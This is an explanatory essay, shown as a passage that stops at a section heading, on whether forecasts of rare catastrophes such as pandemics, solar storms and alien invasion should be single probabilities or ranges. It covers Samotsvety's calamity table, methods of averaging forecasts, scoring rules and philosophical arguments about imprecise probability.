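# Single Numbers or Ranges for Rare Catastrophes: How to Forecast Events Like Pandemics and Alien Invasion

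## What a forecast of a rare catastrophe says

Forecasting rare catastrophes means putting probabilities on harmful events that seldom or never happen, such as a pandemic that kills millions, a world war, or an asteroid landing on a city. Risk analysts call an event with a low probability and a very large loss a tail risk. Most forecasts of tail risks are point estimates, which give a single probability for the event, such as 1 in 1,000. Governments and insurers use these numbers to decide how much to spend on protection, and researchers use them to compare threats to civilisation.

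People disagree about whether a forecast of a rare catastrophe should be a single number. Some critics prefer a range, others want a curve showing how likely losses of every size are, and a few would keep such figures out of policy altogether. Some of the figures come from a count of past events, some from a formula, some from the hunches of three or four people, and many from a mixture of these.

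Probability can mean the rate at which an event occurs over many repetitions (the frequentist reading) or a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in (the Bayesian reading). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published figures for 13 kinds of hazard and noted that the Bayesian reading dominates the study of threats to humanity's survival. A forecast of an alien invasion almost has to be Bayesian, since there is no record of invasions to count.

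### The Samotsvety table

In October 2024 Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, published probabilities for 16 calamities. Seven members estimated the chance that each calamity would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

| Calamity | Probability | Published range | Individual forecasts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% | 5 |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% | 6 |
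| The unexpected | 21% | 15% to 30% | 4 |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% | 4 |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | 6 |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% | 3 |
| Unintentional biochemical harm | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | 3 |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | model |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% | 6 |
| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2% to 2% | 4 |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% | model |
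| Shutdown of a simulated universe | 0.13% | 0.001% to 3% | 4 |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | none | model |
| Alien invasion | 0.00014% | 0.00000025% to 0.1% | 3 |
| Vacuum decay and other strange physics | under about 0.000001% | none | model |

The rows overlap, so adding up the column would count some disasters several times. If someone used an AI-designed biological weapon during a third world war, for example, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and the war.

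The forecasts depend heavily on the million-death threshold. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 is terrible, but its 5,572 confirmed deaths by 14 November (Global.health, 2026) are less than 1% of that threshold. The probabilities drop steeply as the threshold rises. Samotsvety put the risk from volcanoes at 1% per decade, while the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put it at about 0.001%. The two figures hardly conflict, because Ord's is for supervolcanoes, which are far rarer than eruptions that could kill a million people.

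A few rows of the table do not match the detailed entries beneath it. The table gives a 23% chance of war and a 12% chance of a third world war, while the entries give 25% and 15%. Each entry probably leaves out one person's forecast, because adding a forecast of 18% for war and 5% for a world war reproduces the table's figures, and these are the low ends of the published ranges. There are so few forecasters that one answer changes the estimated chance of a world war by three percentage points.

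The table is two years old, but Samotsvety does not seem to have replaced it, since it still headed the group's list of posts in February 2026. Newer numbers come from Sentinel, an early-warning team that uses language models to sift millions of news items a week and has human forecasters put probabilities on what turns up. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the 2024 table, also writes Sentinel's newsletter. In April, Sempere (2026) reported a 1.6% chance of a US civil war by 2030, from forecasts between 0.45% and 3.5%. This is not an update of the 0.92% in the table, because the period is shorter, there is no death threshold, and the forecasters assumed that a pact between US states to award their electoral votes by the national popular vote would not take effect before the 2028 election.

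### A natural pandemic

The pandemic row starts from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the last hundred years that killed on the required scale: the influenza of 1957–58, the Hong Kong flu, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Four in a hundred years is 4% a year. The chance of getting through one year without a new pandemic is then 96%, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, or 66.5%. That leaves 33.5% for at least one pandemic in the decade:

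1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 = 0.335

This simple calculation depends on the choice of window and the choice of what to count. The influenza of 1918–20, the worst of the twentieth century, falls just outside the hundred years. Starting the count in 1918 gives five pandemics and about 38%. Samotsvety also counted the years in which pandemics killed more than 0.0118% of the world's population, which is a million people at the population expected for 2029. There were twelve, and treating them as separate events would give 72% for the decade. But a pandemic that lasts several years is still one pandemic, and a year above that threshold followed a year below it only four times, so the count is again four.

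A narrower class of event gives a much smaller number. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, counted only influenza pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 and found one in 122 years, or about 0.8% a year and 8% a decade. H5N1 bird flu had never caused a pandemic, so the institute estimated its chance with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. No events in 100 years then becomes a 1 in 102 chance for the next year. This avoids giving an event a probability of zero only because it has not happened yet.

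Samotsvety's forecasters then adjusted the 33.5% estimate. Medicine has better treatments and antibiotics than it had for most of the last century, and governments learned something from COVID-19. But many people may refuse masks and closures next time, travel spreads infections faster, antibiotic resistance is growing, and H5N1 and monkeypox could plausibly cause a pandemic. The six forecasts were 30%, 28%, 25%, 24%, 21.6% and 10%. All are below 33.5%, so every forecaster gave the reassuring reasons more weight than the worrying ones.

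To print one number, the group needed an aggregate, a single figure that combines several people's forecasts. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 23.1%. The median, the midpoint of the list, is 24.5%. The geometric mean, the sixth root of the six forecasts multiplied together, is 21.9%. Samotsvety described its method in one place as a geometric mean of probabilities and in another as a geometric mean of odds. (A 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.) Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability gives 22.2%. The choice of method makes very little difference for the pandemic row, because the highest forecast is only three times the lowest.

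### An alien invasion

The alien row has no base rate to start from. Three forecasters answered, giving 0.1% (1 in 1,000), 0.0001% (1 in a million) and 0.00000025% (1 in 400 million). Two of them left comments. One wrote only "lol no", and the other wrote "Running with Tristan Cook's estimate here."

Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a median chance of about 2.5 in a million that grabby aliens will reach Earth in the next thousand years. Grabby aliens are civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. The idea comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, which argued that such civilisations suit empirical study better than quiet ones because they would be much easier to notice.

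That figure is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess. Cook offered it when a reader asked for the highest probability that reasonable choices in the model could produce. It assumes an initial 80% confidence that humanity is not alone, and that the aliens are hiding, which explains why astronomers see none. It also uses the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for a universe with more observers. The estimates depend heavily on rules like this one. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, described Cook's main subject as how the estimates change with a person's approach to such reasoning. Cook has also admitted to choosing some of his starting assumptions more or less arbitrarily, though he reached the same conclusions when he spread the probability more evenly within the same limits.

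Spread evenly over a thousand years, Cook's estimate of 2.5 in a million is 0.0000025% per decade. The lowest forecast in the row is ten times lower, 0.00000025%, which is Cook's chance for a single year. The forecaster may have had a reason to divide by ten again, for instance that aliens who arrive might not kill a million people, or may have made a mistake. Readers couldn't tell which from the table, and they wouldn't notice the discrepancy because the two numbers look alike on the page.

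The three forecasts span a 400,000-fold range, so the choice of aggregate, which barely mattered for pandemics, matters a great deal here. The geometric mean, which the table reports, is 0.00014%, or about 1 in 740,000. The arithmetic mean is roughly 250 times higher, at 0.033%, or about 1 in 3,000. The median is 0.0001%.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. It is roughly 0.1% divided by three, and the other two people could have written any small number while barely changing it. The geometric mean works on ratios, so it treats the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million as equal to the step from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, and it responds to small forecasts as much as to large ones. Restoring the possibly missing factor of ten in the lowest forecast would roughly double the published number, to 0.00029%. The simulation row has the same weakness. One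 forecaster there gave "<0.001%", and a comment on the row reads, "Unfalsifiable! I will add more zeros." Three more zeros from that person would have cut the aggregate from 0.13% to about 0.02%, and a forecast of exactly zero would have made it zero.

If a reader thinks one of the three forecasters has the right probability but has no idea which, each forecast gets a weight of one third, and the chance of an invasion is their arithmetic mean. If the reader instead thinks all three are looking at the same evidence and misjudging it by some random factor, up or down, the errors cancel on a scale of ratios, and a geometric mean is the better guess. The geometric mean of odds also responds consistently to new evidence, because if all the forecasters learn the same fact and multiply their odds by the same amount, the aggregate odds change by that amount too. For an insurer, or anyone else who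 multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, I think the argument for the arithmetic mean is hard to reject, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 should affect the estimate.

The choice of mean even changes which disaster ranks as more likely. Samotsvety based its asteroid figure on how often objects hit Earth. An object like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrives about every 300 years and has perhaps a 0.3% chance of hitting a dense city, which comes to 0.01% per decade. Rarer, larger objects, some of which could be deflected, add another 0.01%. An asteroid disaster is therefore about 150 times as likely as an alien one by the geometric mean, but less likely by the arithmetic mean.

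Gaps like this between a mean and a median appear wherever the uncertainty covers many powers of ten. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg and two co-authors, gives an extreme case in its estimate of how many civilisations the Milky Way holds. Such estimates usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven quantities, including the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. The paper replaced the usual single guesses with ranges wide enough to reflect what scientists do not know. The resulting distribution had a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of about one. The mean is so large because a small share of the possibilities involve a very crowded galaxy.

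### Four things that people call a range

The published ranges in the table look alike, but they come from different operations. It helps to keep four things apart.

The spread of forecasts is the gap between the lowest and highest probability that different people give. Most of the ranges in the table are spreads. The 10% to 30% range for a pandemic means that the lowest forecast was 10% and the highest was 30%. Only those two forecasts determine the spread, so asking more people can widen it but never narrow it. Spreads are still useful because they show disagreement that an average hides. In *Avian flu outbreak risks in 2023*, forecasts on a conditional question about human outbreaks ranged from 4.2% to 41%, partly because forecasters disagreed about whether health authorities could contain the virus once it was spreading. Sempere reported that the chance of a US civil war by 2030 rises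 only from 1.6% to 2% if the popular-vote pact takes effect, but one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%.

Forecasters can give similar numbers and still be unsure. The three forecasts for biological weapons, 2%, 2% and 2.5%, have the narrowest range in the table, but a comment on the same row describes a rough model that puts the chance anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

A probability range is a lower and an upper probability from one source for one event. The best example is in the comments on the AI row, where a forecaster writes, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%". The forecaster suggests taking the geometric mean of the two figures, which is 2%, and 2% is one of the six forecasts listed. If that forecast is the same person's, it reduces a hundredfold range to a single number. The published range for the row, 1% to 40%, excludes the forecaster's low end. On the theory of imprecise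 probability, which some philosophers accept, a rational belief may be a set of probabilities instead of one number. They would disagree with most people, who would describe the oscillation as a failure to make up one's mind.

People also confuse probability ranges with resilience, which is how little they would expect a probability to move if more evidence came in. The table lists nearly equal point estimates of 22% for a natural pandemic and 21% for "the unexpected", meaning any calamity that the group did not think to list. A century of records supports the pandemic figure, and another month of reading would probably shift it by a few points. Almost no evidence supports the figure for "the unexpected", and one forecaster remarked there that "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

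A 90% interval calculated from a model contains the true value with 90% probability, provided the model's assumptions hold. The less the data constrain the estimate, the wider the interval. In a preprint on the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026), researchers estimated that H5N1 kills 15.3% of the people it infects, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 64.2%. The same method applied to COVID-19 gave 2.8%, with an interval from 2.5% to 3.1%. The researchers advised governments to plan for both the central H5N1 estimate and a death rate as high as 70%.

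The interval leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. David Roodman, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance per decade of a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, the most powerful on record. He fitted a curve to recent storms and got 0.7%, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 11.9%. Laplace's rule, applied to the years since 1859, gives 11.3%, just inside the top of his interval. Estimates by geologists and historians who reconstruct older storms imply 6.4%. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love, whom Beard and colleagues quote, concluded that the chance lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Beard and colleagues also found that two sets of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed more than ten-million-fold.

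The solar-storm row shows how a model's interval turns into a point estimate. Samotsvety multiplied a 4.1% to 11.3% chance of a Carrington-sized storm by a 0.01% to 10% chance that such a storm kills a million people. Treating both as lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped on a scale of powers of ten, reproduces the published interval of 0.00066% to 0.71%. The resulting curve has a median of 0.02% and a mean of 0.2%, and the table gives the mean. So Samotsvety summarised its uncertainty about solar storms with an arithmetic mean and its disagreement about aliens with a geometric one. The storm is about 1,400 times as likely as the invasion in the table, but would be six times as likely if both figures were arithmetic means.

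Not every "model" range is an interval in this sense, either. The group tried three methods for volcanoes, which gave 1.5% to 5%, 0.47% to 2.35%, and 0.094% to 0.48%, and then chose 0.2% to 2% by judgement.

An outcome distribution gives the probability of every size of loss, rather than only the probability of passing one threshold. In the Samotsvety table, a pandemic that kills 1.1 million people in a year counts the same as one that kills 100 million. The forecasters in *Bird Flu* instead estimated how many people the virus would kill worldwide by the end of 2027. Their median was about 670 deaths, but they saw a 20% chance of more than 120,000 and a 10% chance of more than a million. This range describes possible death tolls, and a forecaster could give it while being certain of each probability. The average of the distribution is more than 100,000 deaths, about 150 times the median.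 Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the largest events dominate the total or the average like this.

A forecast can also combine different kinds of range. Sempere reported that Sentinel's forecasters saw a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion of damage within a year, and a 5% chance of one causing more than $78 billion. Both are points on an outcome distribution. The bracket given with the $78 billion, "$10B to $300B", is the spread of forecasts for the 5% point. The median of the same answers was $100 billion, so the method of averaging again changed the result.

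### Scoring a probability

The outcome at the end of the decade can't show whether a single forecast of 22% was right or wrong, so forecasters judge many forecasts together. The simplest test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gave 50 events a 20% chance each is well calibrated at that level if 10 of them happened. If 25 happened, the forecasts were too low, and 50% would have been well calibrated.

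Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Tournaments therefore use scores that also reward giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Entrants whom organisers pick out for their strong records are called superforecasters.

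The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a pandemic 22% and another gives it 10%. If no pandemic comes, they score 0.22² = 0.048 and 0.10² = 0.010, and the 10% forecaster wins. If one does come, they score 0.78² = 0.608 and 0.90² = 0.810, and the 22% forecaster wins by a good deal more. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both outcomes, "pandemic" and "no pandemic", which doubles every figure.)

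The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probability. Someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. For example, a forecaster who believes 22% expects a score of 0.172 if they state 22%, and 0.186 if they state 10% to look calm.

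The logarithmic score is proper too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The 22% forecaster scores 0.25 if no pandemic comes and 1.51 if one does. The logarithmic score separates very small probabilities much more than the Brier score does. If aliens did invade, the three forecasters in the alien row would get Brier scores of 0.998, 0.999998 and a number closer still to 1, so the Brier score would barely distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 400 million. Their logarithmic scores would be 6.9, 13.8 and 19.8. A forecaster who had given a probability of zero would score infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

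All three forecasters expect no invasion by 2034. If they are right, the 1-in-1,000 forecaster's logarithmic score will be one thousandth of a point worse than the 1-in-400-million forecaster's. With a gap that small, we would need a very large number of such questions to judge which of them to believe.

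## The case for a single number

Defenders of point estimates usually start by arguing that decisions already imply probability judgments. Suppose a government could buy a vaccine stockpile for $200 million, and the stockpile would prevent $100 billion of losses if a particular pandemic came. On average, the purchase pays for itself if the chance of that pandemic is above 1 in 500. Either buying or declining implies a judgment about whether the chance is that high, even if no one states a number. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, make the same point about foreign policy. Nobody can sensibly support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make it worthwhile, so analysts are already judging probabilities and may as well do it carefully.

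A single purchase only shows whether the minister thinks the chance is above or below 1 in 500, though, not the exact probability. Someone who thinks the chance is "somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50" can buy the stockpile without being more exact. But if the stockpile costs $1 billion, the break-even chance is 1 in 100, which falls inside that range. The minister still has to decide whether to buy, and the range is no longer enough to settle it.

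### Numbers and words

Officials often describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy apparently took it as encouragement, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed.

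Readers disagree just as widely about ordinary words for probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people turned such words into percentages. For "possible", the middle half of the answers covered as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning also depends on the subject. Most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted is a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain.

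Words are least useful for very small probabilities. Scott Alexander (2024) points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would take entirely new physics. One seven-step scale for US intelligence analysts uses "remote" for everything up to 14%. On that scale, 13 of the 16 rows in Samotsvety's table would be "remote", including both a third world war and an alien invasion, though the table makes the war about 86,000 times as likely. The three people who forecast the invasion would probably all have called it extremely unlikely and not noticed that their estimates differed.

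Alexander uses three coins to answer the common objection that forecasters who give a single number claim more knowledge than they have. The first coin is fair. The second is biased, but you don't know which way. The third may not be a coin at all, and somebody has arbitrarily labelled half of its outcomes "heads". The chance of heads is 50% for each, even though you know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. On this view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask the forecaster.

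Alexander also argues that single numbers are useful in practice. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using 17% than by using 22% or a random number. Events that the group gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and the group updates its forecasts sensibly when news arrives. He sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event.

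This is a good argument for 17%, because there are enough forecasts of that size to check, but nobody can run the same check on 1 in 740,000. Alexander's advice for people who know nothing is also weaker. He writes that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something after all. But 50% is only natural when there are exactly two options. Someone who knows nothing about a six-horse race shouldn't give each horse 50%, and it's hard to say how many alternatives there are to a catastrophe that nobody has listed.

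### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a number makes forecasts more accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two bins stand for phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three stand for low, medium and high confidence, and seven for a scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, and higher scores mean worse forecasts.

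| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages for superforecasters, the top 2% each year, are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so even a small increase in error is a large percentage change. A few questions also pull the averages up. On the median question, using seven bins worsened superforecasters' scores by 10.2% and the scores of all forecasters together by 1.2%. Using seven words instead of numbers therefore hurt the best forecasters much more than ordinary ones.

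For tail risks, the most relevant results concern forecasts near 0% or 100%. When superforecasters gave an event 14% or less, or 86% or more, rounding their forecasts to seven bins made their Brier scores 85.8% worse on average and 32.2% worse at the median. For all forecasters together, rounding these extreme forecasts made Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong, rounding improved the median by 7.5%, so many people who wrote 1% would have done better to write 7%. Of all the forecasts, 19% were a flat 0% or 100%, which the researchers had to change to 1% and 99% to avoid infinite penalties.

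These were ordinary geopolitical questions, such as who would win Russia's presidential election or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date, and people answered them an average of 76 days before the deadline. The results show that good forecasters can tell 3% from 10%. Because the finest scale in the study was whole percentages, the results can't show that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

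The arithmetic suggests that coarse words would make forecasts of rare events less accurate if someone could estimate such small probabilities correctly. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a seven-bin scale rounds a correct forecast to 7.1%. The expected Brier score becomes about six times worse.

Forecasters didn't seem to need unusual traits to benefit from precision. Education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted who gained from more precise probabilities once the researchers controlled for skill, while a one-hour training session and working in a team both helped. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bins.

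### Averaging over an uncertain probability

Forecasters of rare disasters often have several probabilities in mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks one of two theories is right and each is equally likely. The probability of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 under the first theory and 1 in a billion under the second. Weighting each probability by the chance that its theory is right gives an overall probability of 1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.0005000005, or about 1 in 2,000.

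The same sum works for any number of candidate probabilities. If f(p) is the weight that the forecaster puts on each candidate p between 0 and 1, the probability of the event is

P = ∫ p f(p) dp

which is the mean of the distribution. The rest of its shape drops out. For a one-off event, a person who is sure that the chance is 1 in 2,000 and a person torn between the two theories should pay the same for insurance. To see why, picture a million planets, half of each kind. About 500 of them would suffer the disaster, which is 1 in 2,000, and practically all of those would be planets of the dangerous kind.

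As with the arithmetic mean of the alien forecasts, the result depends almost entirely on the highest figure. A forecaster should therefore spend their time on whether that figure could be right and how much weight it deserves, because refining the low one would barely change the result.

Friedman and colleagues move a forecast to the middle of its bin, because a probability that could lie anywhere between 45% and 55% has a mean of 50%. They note that this averaging is valid for probabilities but not for quantities. A hospital system facing an even chance of no patients or 200,000 patients can't simply plan for 100,000.

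### When the risk repeats

The step stops working when someone averages a yearly probability and then uses the average year after year. If a disaster is known to have a 1% chance every year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. Now suppose the yearly chance is either 0% or 2%, with even odds. The mean is still 1%, and for next year alone the two cases are identical. But over the century the chance of no disaster is

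½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98^100 = 0.57

or 57%. The chance of at least one disaster is 63% in the first case and 43% in the second.

A forecaster who knows the yearly risk is 1% and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or zero both expect an average of one disaster per century. For the second forecaster, all of the expected disasters come from the possibility that the risk is 2%, so each quiet year is evidence that it is zero. After a hundred quiet years, the second forecaster should think there is only a 12% chance that the yearly risk is 2%, which puts the risk for the following year at about 0.23%. The first forecaster would still say 1%.

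Exposure in many places at once works the same way. Suppose an insurer covers 100 dams of one design, each with a 1% chance of failing. If 1% is a firm figure and the failures are independent, the chance of five or more failures is about 0.3%. If the design is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% chance of failing, the chance of five or more failures is about 2.5%. This uncertainty about the design makes the insurer more likely to have no failures, but also more likely to go bankrupt.

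The effect is small when the uncertainty is modest and the period short. The pandemic calculation behind Samotsvety's 22% assumed a known rate of 4% a year and gave 33.5% for the decade. If the rate were equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the decade's probability would be 32.2%. In all of these cases, a forecaster can still give a single number by averaging the probabilities for the whole period under each possible rate, rather than starting from the average yearly rate.

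### When a few high values make up the average

Some people object that a mean misleads when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Samotsvety's 0.2% estimate for a deadly solar storm is the mean of a distribution whose median is 0.02%. Under that distribution, there is about an 86% chance that the risk is below 0.2%, so a reader who takes 0.2% as the typical case probably overestimates the danger.

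Multiplying uncertain steps together widens the gap between the average risk and the typical one. Suppose a disaster needs six things to go wrong in turn, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But a typical combination has three low steps and three high ones, which gives 0.07%. High steps can't make up for low ones, because one 10% step cuts the total tenfold and no step can raise it. The risk is below 0.7% in about eight cases out of nine. Nearly 90% of the average comes from the remaining cases, in which at least five steps are at 90%.

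The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that the forecast should be 0.07%. An insurer that sold cover at that price against many unrelated disasters of this kind would pay out more than twenty times what it collected. The median leaves out the rare bad cases, which are part of the risk.

The objection applies better to the assumption that the doubts about each step are independent. If a forecaster who is too gloomy about one step is likely to be too gloomy about all six, the possibilities are closer to a 53% risk (every step at 90%) and a one-in-a-million risk (every step at 10%). With even odds between those two, the mean is 27%. Each step still averages 50%, but the answer is 17 times as high as it would be if the doubts were independent. Forecasters who multiply six best guesses together are assuming independence, usually without noticing.

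The objection is also right that the spread matters to people who can investigate before they act. Suppose the earlier disaster, with a chance of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, would cost $1 trillion, and complete protection would cost $400 million. The expected loss is $500 million, so the protection is worth buying. But a study that showed which theory is true would let the government skip the purchase half the time, so it would be worth up to $200 million. If the government already knew that the chance was exactly 1 in 2,000, the study would be worthless.

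### Giving the resilience separately

A forecaster can tell readers about this and still give a single number, by stating the probability precisely and then stating its resilience. Samotsvety's 22% for a natural pandemic might become "22%, and another month of work would probably move it by two or three points". The 21% for "the unexpected" might become "21%, and another month could easily double or halve it". Readers can then see how the two estimates differ, and both stay precise. A forecaster can also say how much better forecasters might disagree: "12%, but I would not be surprised if a panel of superforecasters said anything from 2% to 40%."

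People often round their forecasts to look modest. But a reader who sees 10% can't tell whether the forecaster means exactly 10% or something near it. Rounding errors also build up in longer calculations. If three factors are each 12% and the forecaster rounds them all to 10%, the product comes out 42% too low.

Resilience describes how much a probability is expected to change, not in which direction, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise a probability should raise it now. In the example with two theories, the study would end at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, which average to the forecaster's original 1 in 2,000. Resilience also gives a practical meaning to a probability of a probability, which Alexander thinks is barely defined outside toy examples. The distribution over p is a forecast of where one's own number would end up after learning more, and a forecaster who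 learns more can check it.

Alexander would leave it to readers to ask how much work went into a number. That is fine in conversation, but most people who find a table of 16 calamities online can't ask. The proposal's weakness is that resilience is also a guess, and for alien invasion it would be a guess about how another guess might change.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

This averaging assumes that forecasters can say how much weight each candidate probability deserves. Philosophers who accept imprecise probability think the evidence is often too limited to justify such weights. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to say that the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and more natural to say only that the chance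 is between 10% and 80%.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still have one number. His argument uses two bets on any claim you like, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Elga offers the two bets, one right after the other, to a person who knows that both are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather in between. Refusing both would be foolish, because taking both gains the person $5 whatever the weather.

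Someone with a single probability p never makes that mistake, because at least one of the bets always has a positive expected gain. Bet A's expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B's is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%.

Suppose a person's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected result runs from a gain of $12.50 at 10% to a loss of $5 at 80%, and Bet B's runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, which seems like a reason to let the person refuse either one, but that would also let them refuse both and miss a sure profit. A town could make the same mistake by rejecting a flood barrier because a flood may never come, then rejecting a profitable development on the flood plain because a flood may come, even though the two projects together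 would have made money with or without a flood.

One way out is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. Elga replies that this brings back the precision the range was meant to avoid. The person must now value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and evidence too thin to justify a probability of 45% is also too thin to justify that price.

Other defenders of ranges say that a person who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B. Elga considers two ways this could work and finds neither believable. If refusing Bet A changes the person's beliefs, then putting on a raincoat would have to make someone more confident of rain. If the requirement comes from a rule about plans or sequences of choices, then a person who cares only about money must treat Bet B differently depending on whether they were offered Bet A a minute ago, although Bet B pays the same in both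 cases.

Elga's conclusion allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different numbers. It also concerns ideal reasoners, and it doesn't help in choosing a number for alien invasion.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the argument fails against people who judge each option by its worst expected result across the whole set of probabilities, because they would foresee the free $5 and take both bets. But people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which is odd for a careful forecaster. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, go further, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make a series of sensible decisions.

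## The case for a range of probabilities

People who defend ranges argue from evidence rather than from bets. Nothing we know about aliens favours 1 in 740,000 over 1 in 700,000 or 1 in 10 million, so a forecaster who states 1 in 740,000 claims knowledge that nobody has. The same objection applies to larger probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of more than four degrees of global warming by 2080. Anyone who puts the chance at 75% must think that much warming exactly as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and it is hard to see what climate evidence could justify so exact a comparison.

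In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley wrote that when there is little information, even clever and thorough reasoning may not reveal a most probable hypothesis. The philosopher James Joyce argues that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence requires. Anna Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* contrasts this with a milder view, that people may use ranges but don't have to. On Joyce's view, all three Samotsvety forecasters made a mistake by giving a single number in their alien forecasts. On the milder view, their single numbers were acceptable, but a fourth forecaster who wrote "somewhere below 1 in 1,000" would have been just as rational.

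Both sides agree that real people can't produce exact probabilities for everything. Defenders of single numbers blame limited brainpower, and think that a perfect reasoner would always have an exact probability. Defenders of ranges think that even a perfect reasoner would have a range when the evidence is poor. Scott Alexander answered that a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both deserve a 50% chance of heads, and that forecasters can describe the difference in their evidence separately. Defenders of ranges reply that these are different beliefs, and that a person can reasonably act differently on them.

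### Ellsberg's urn

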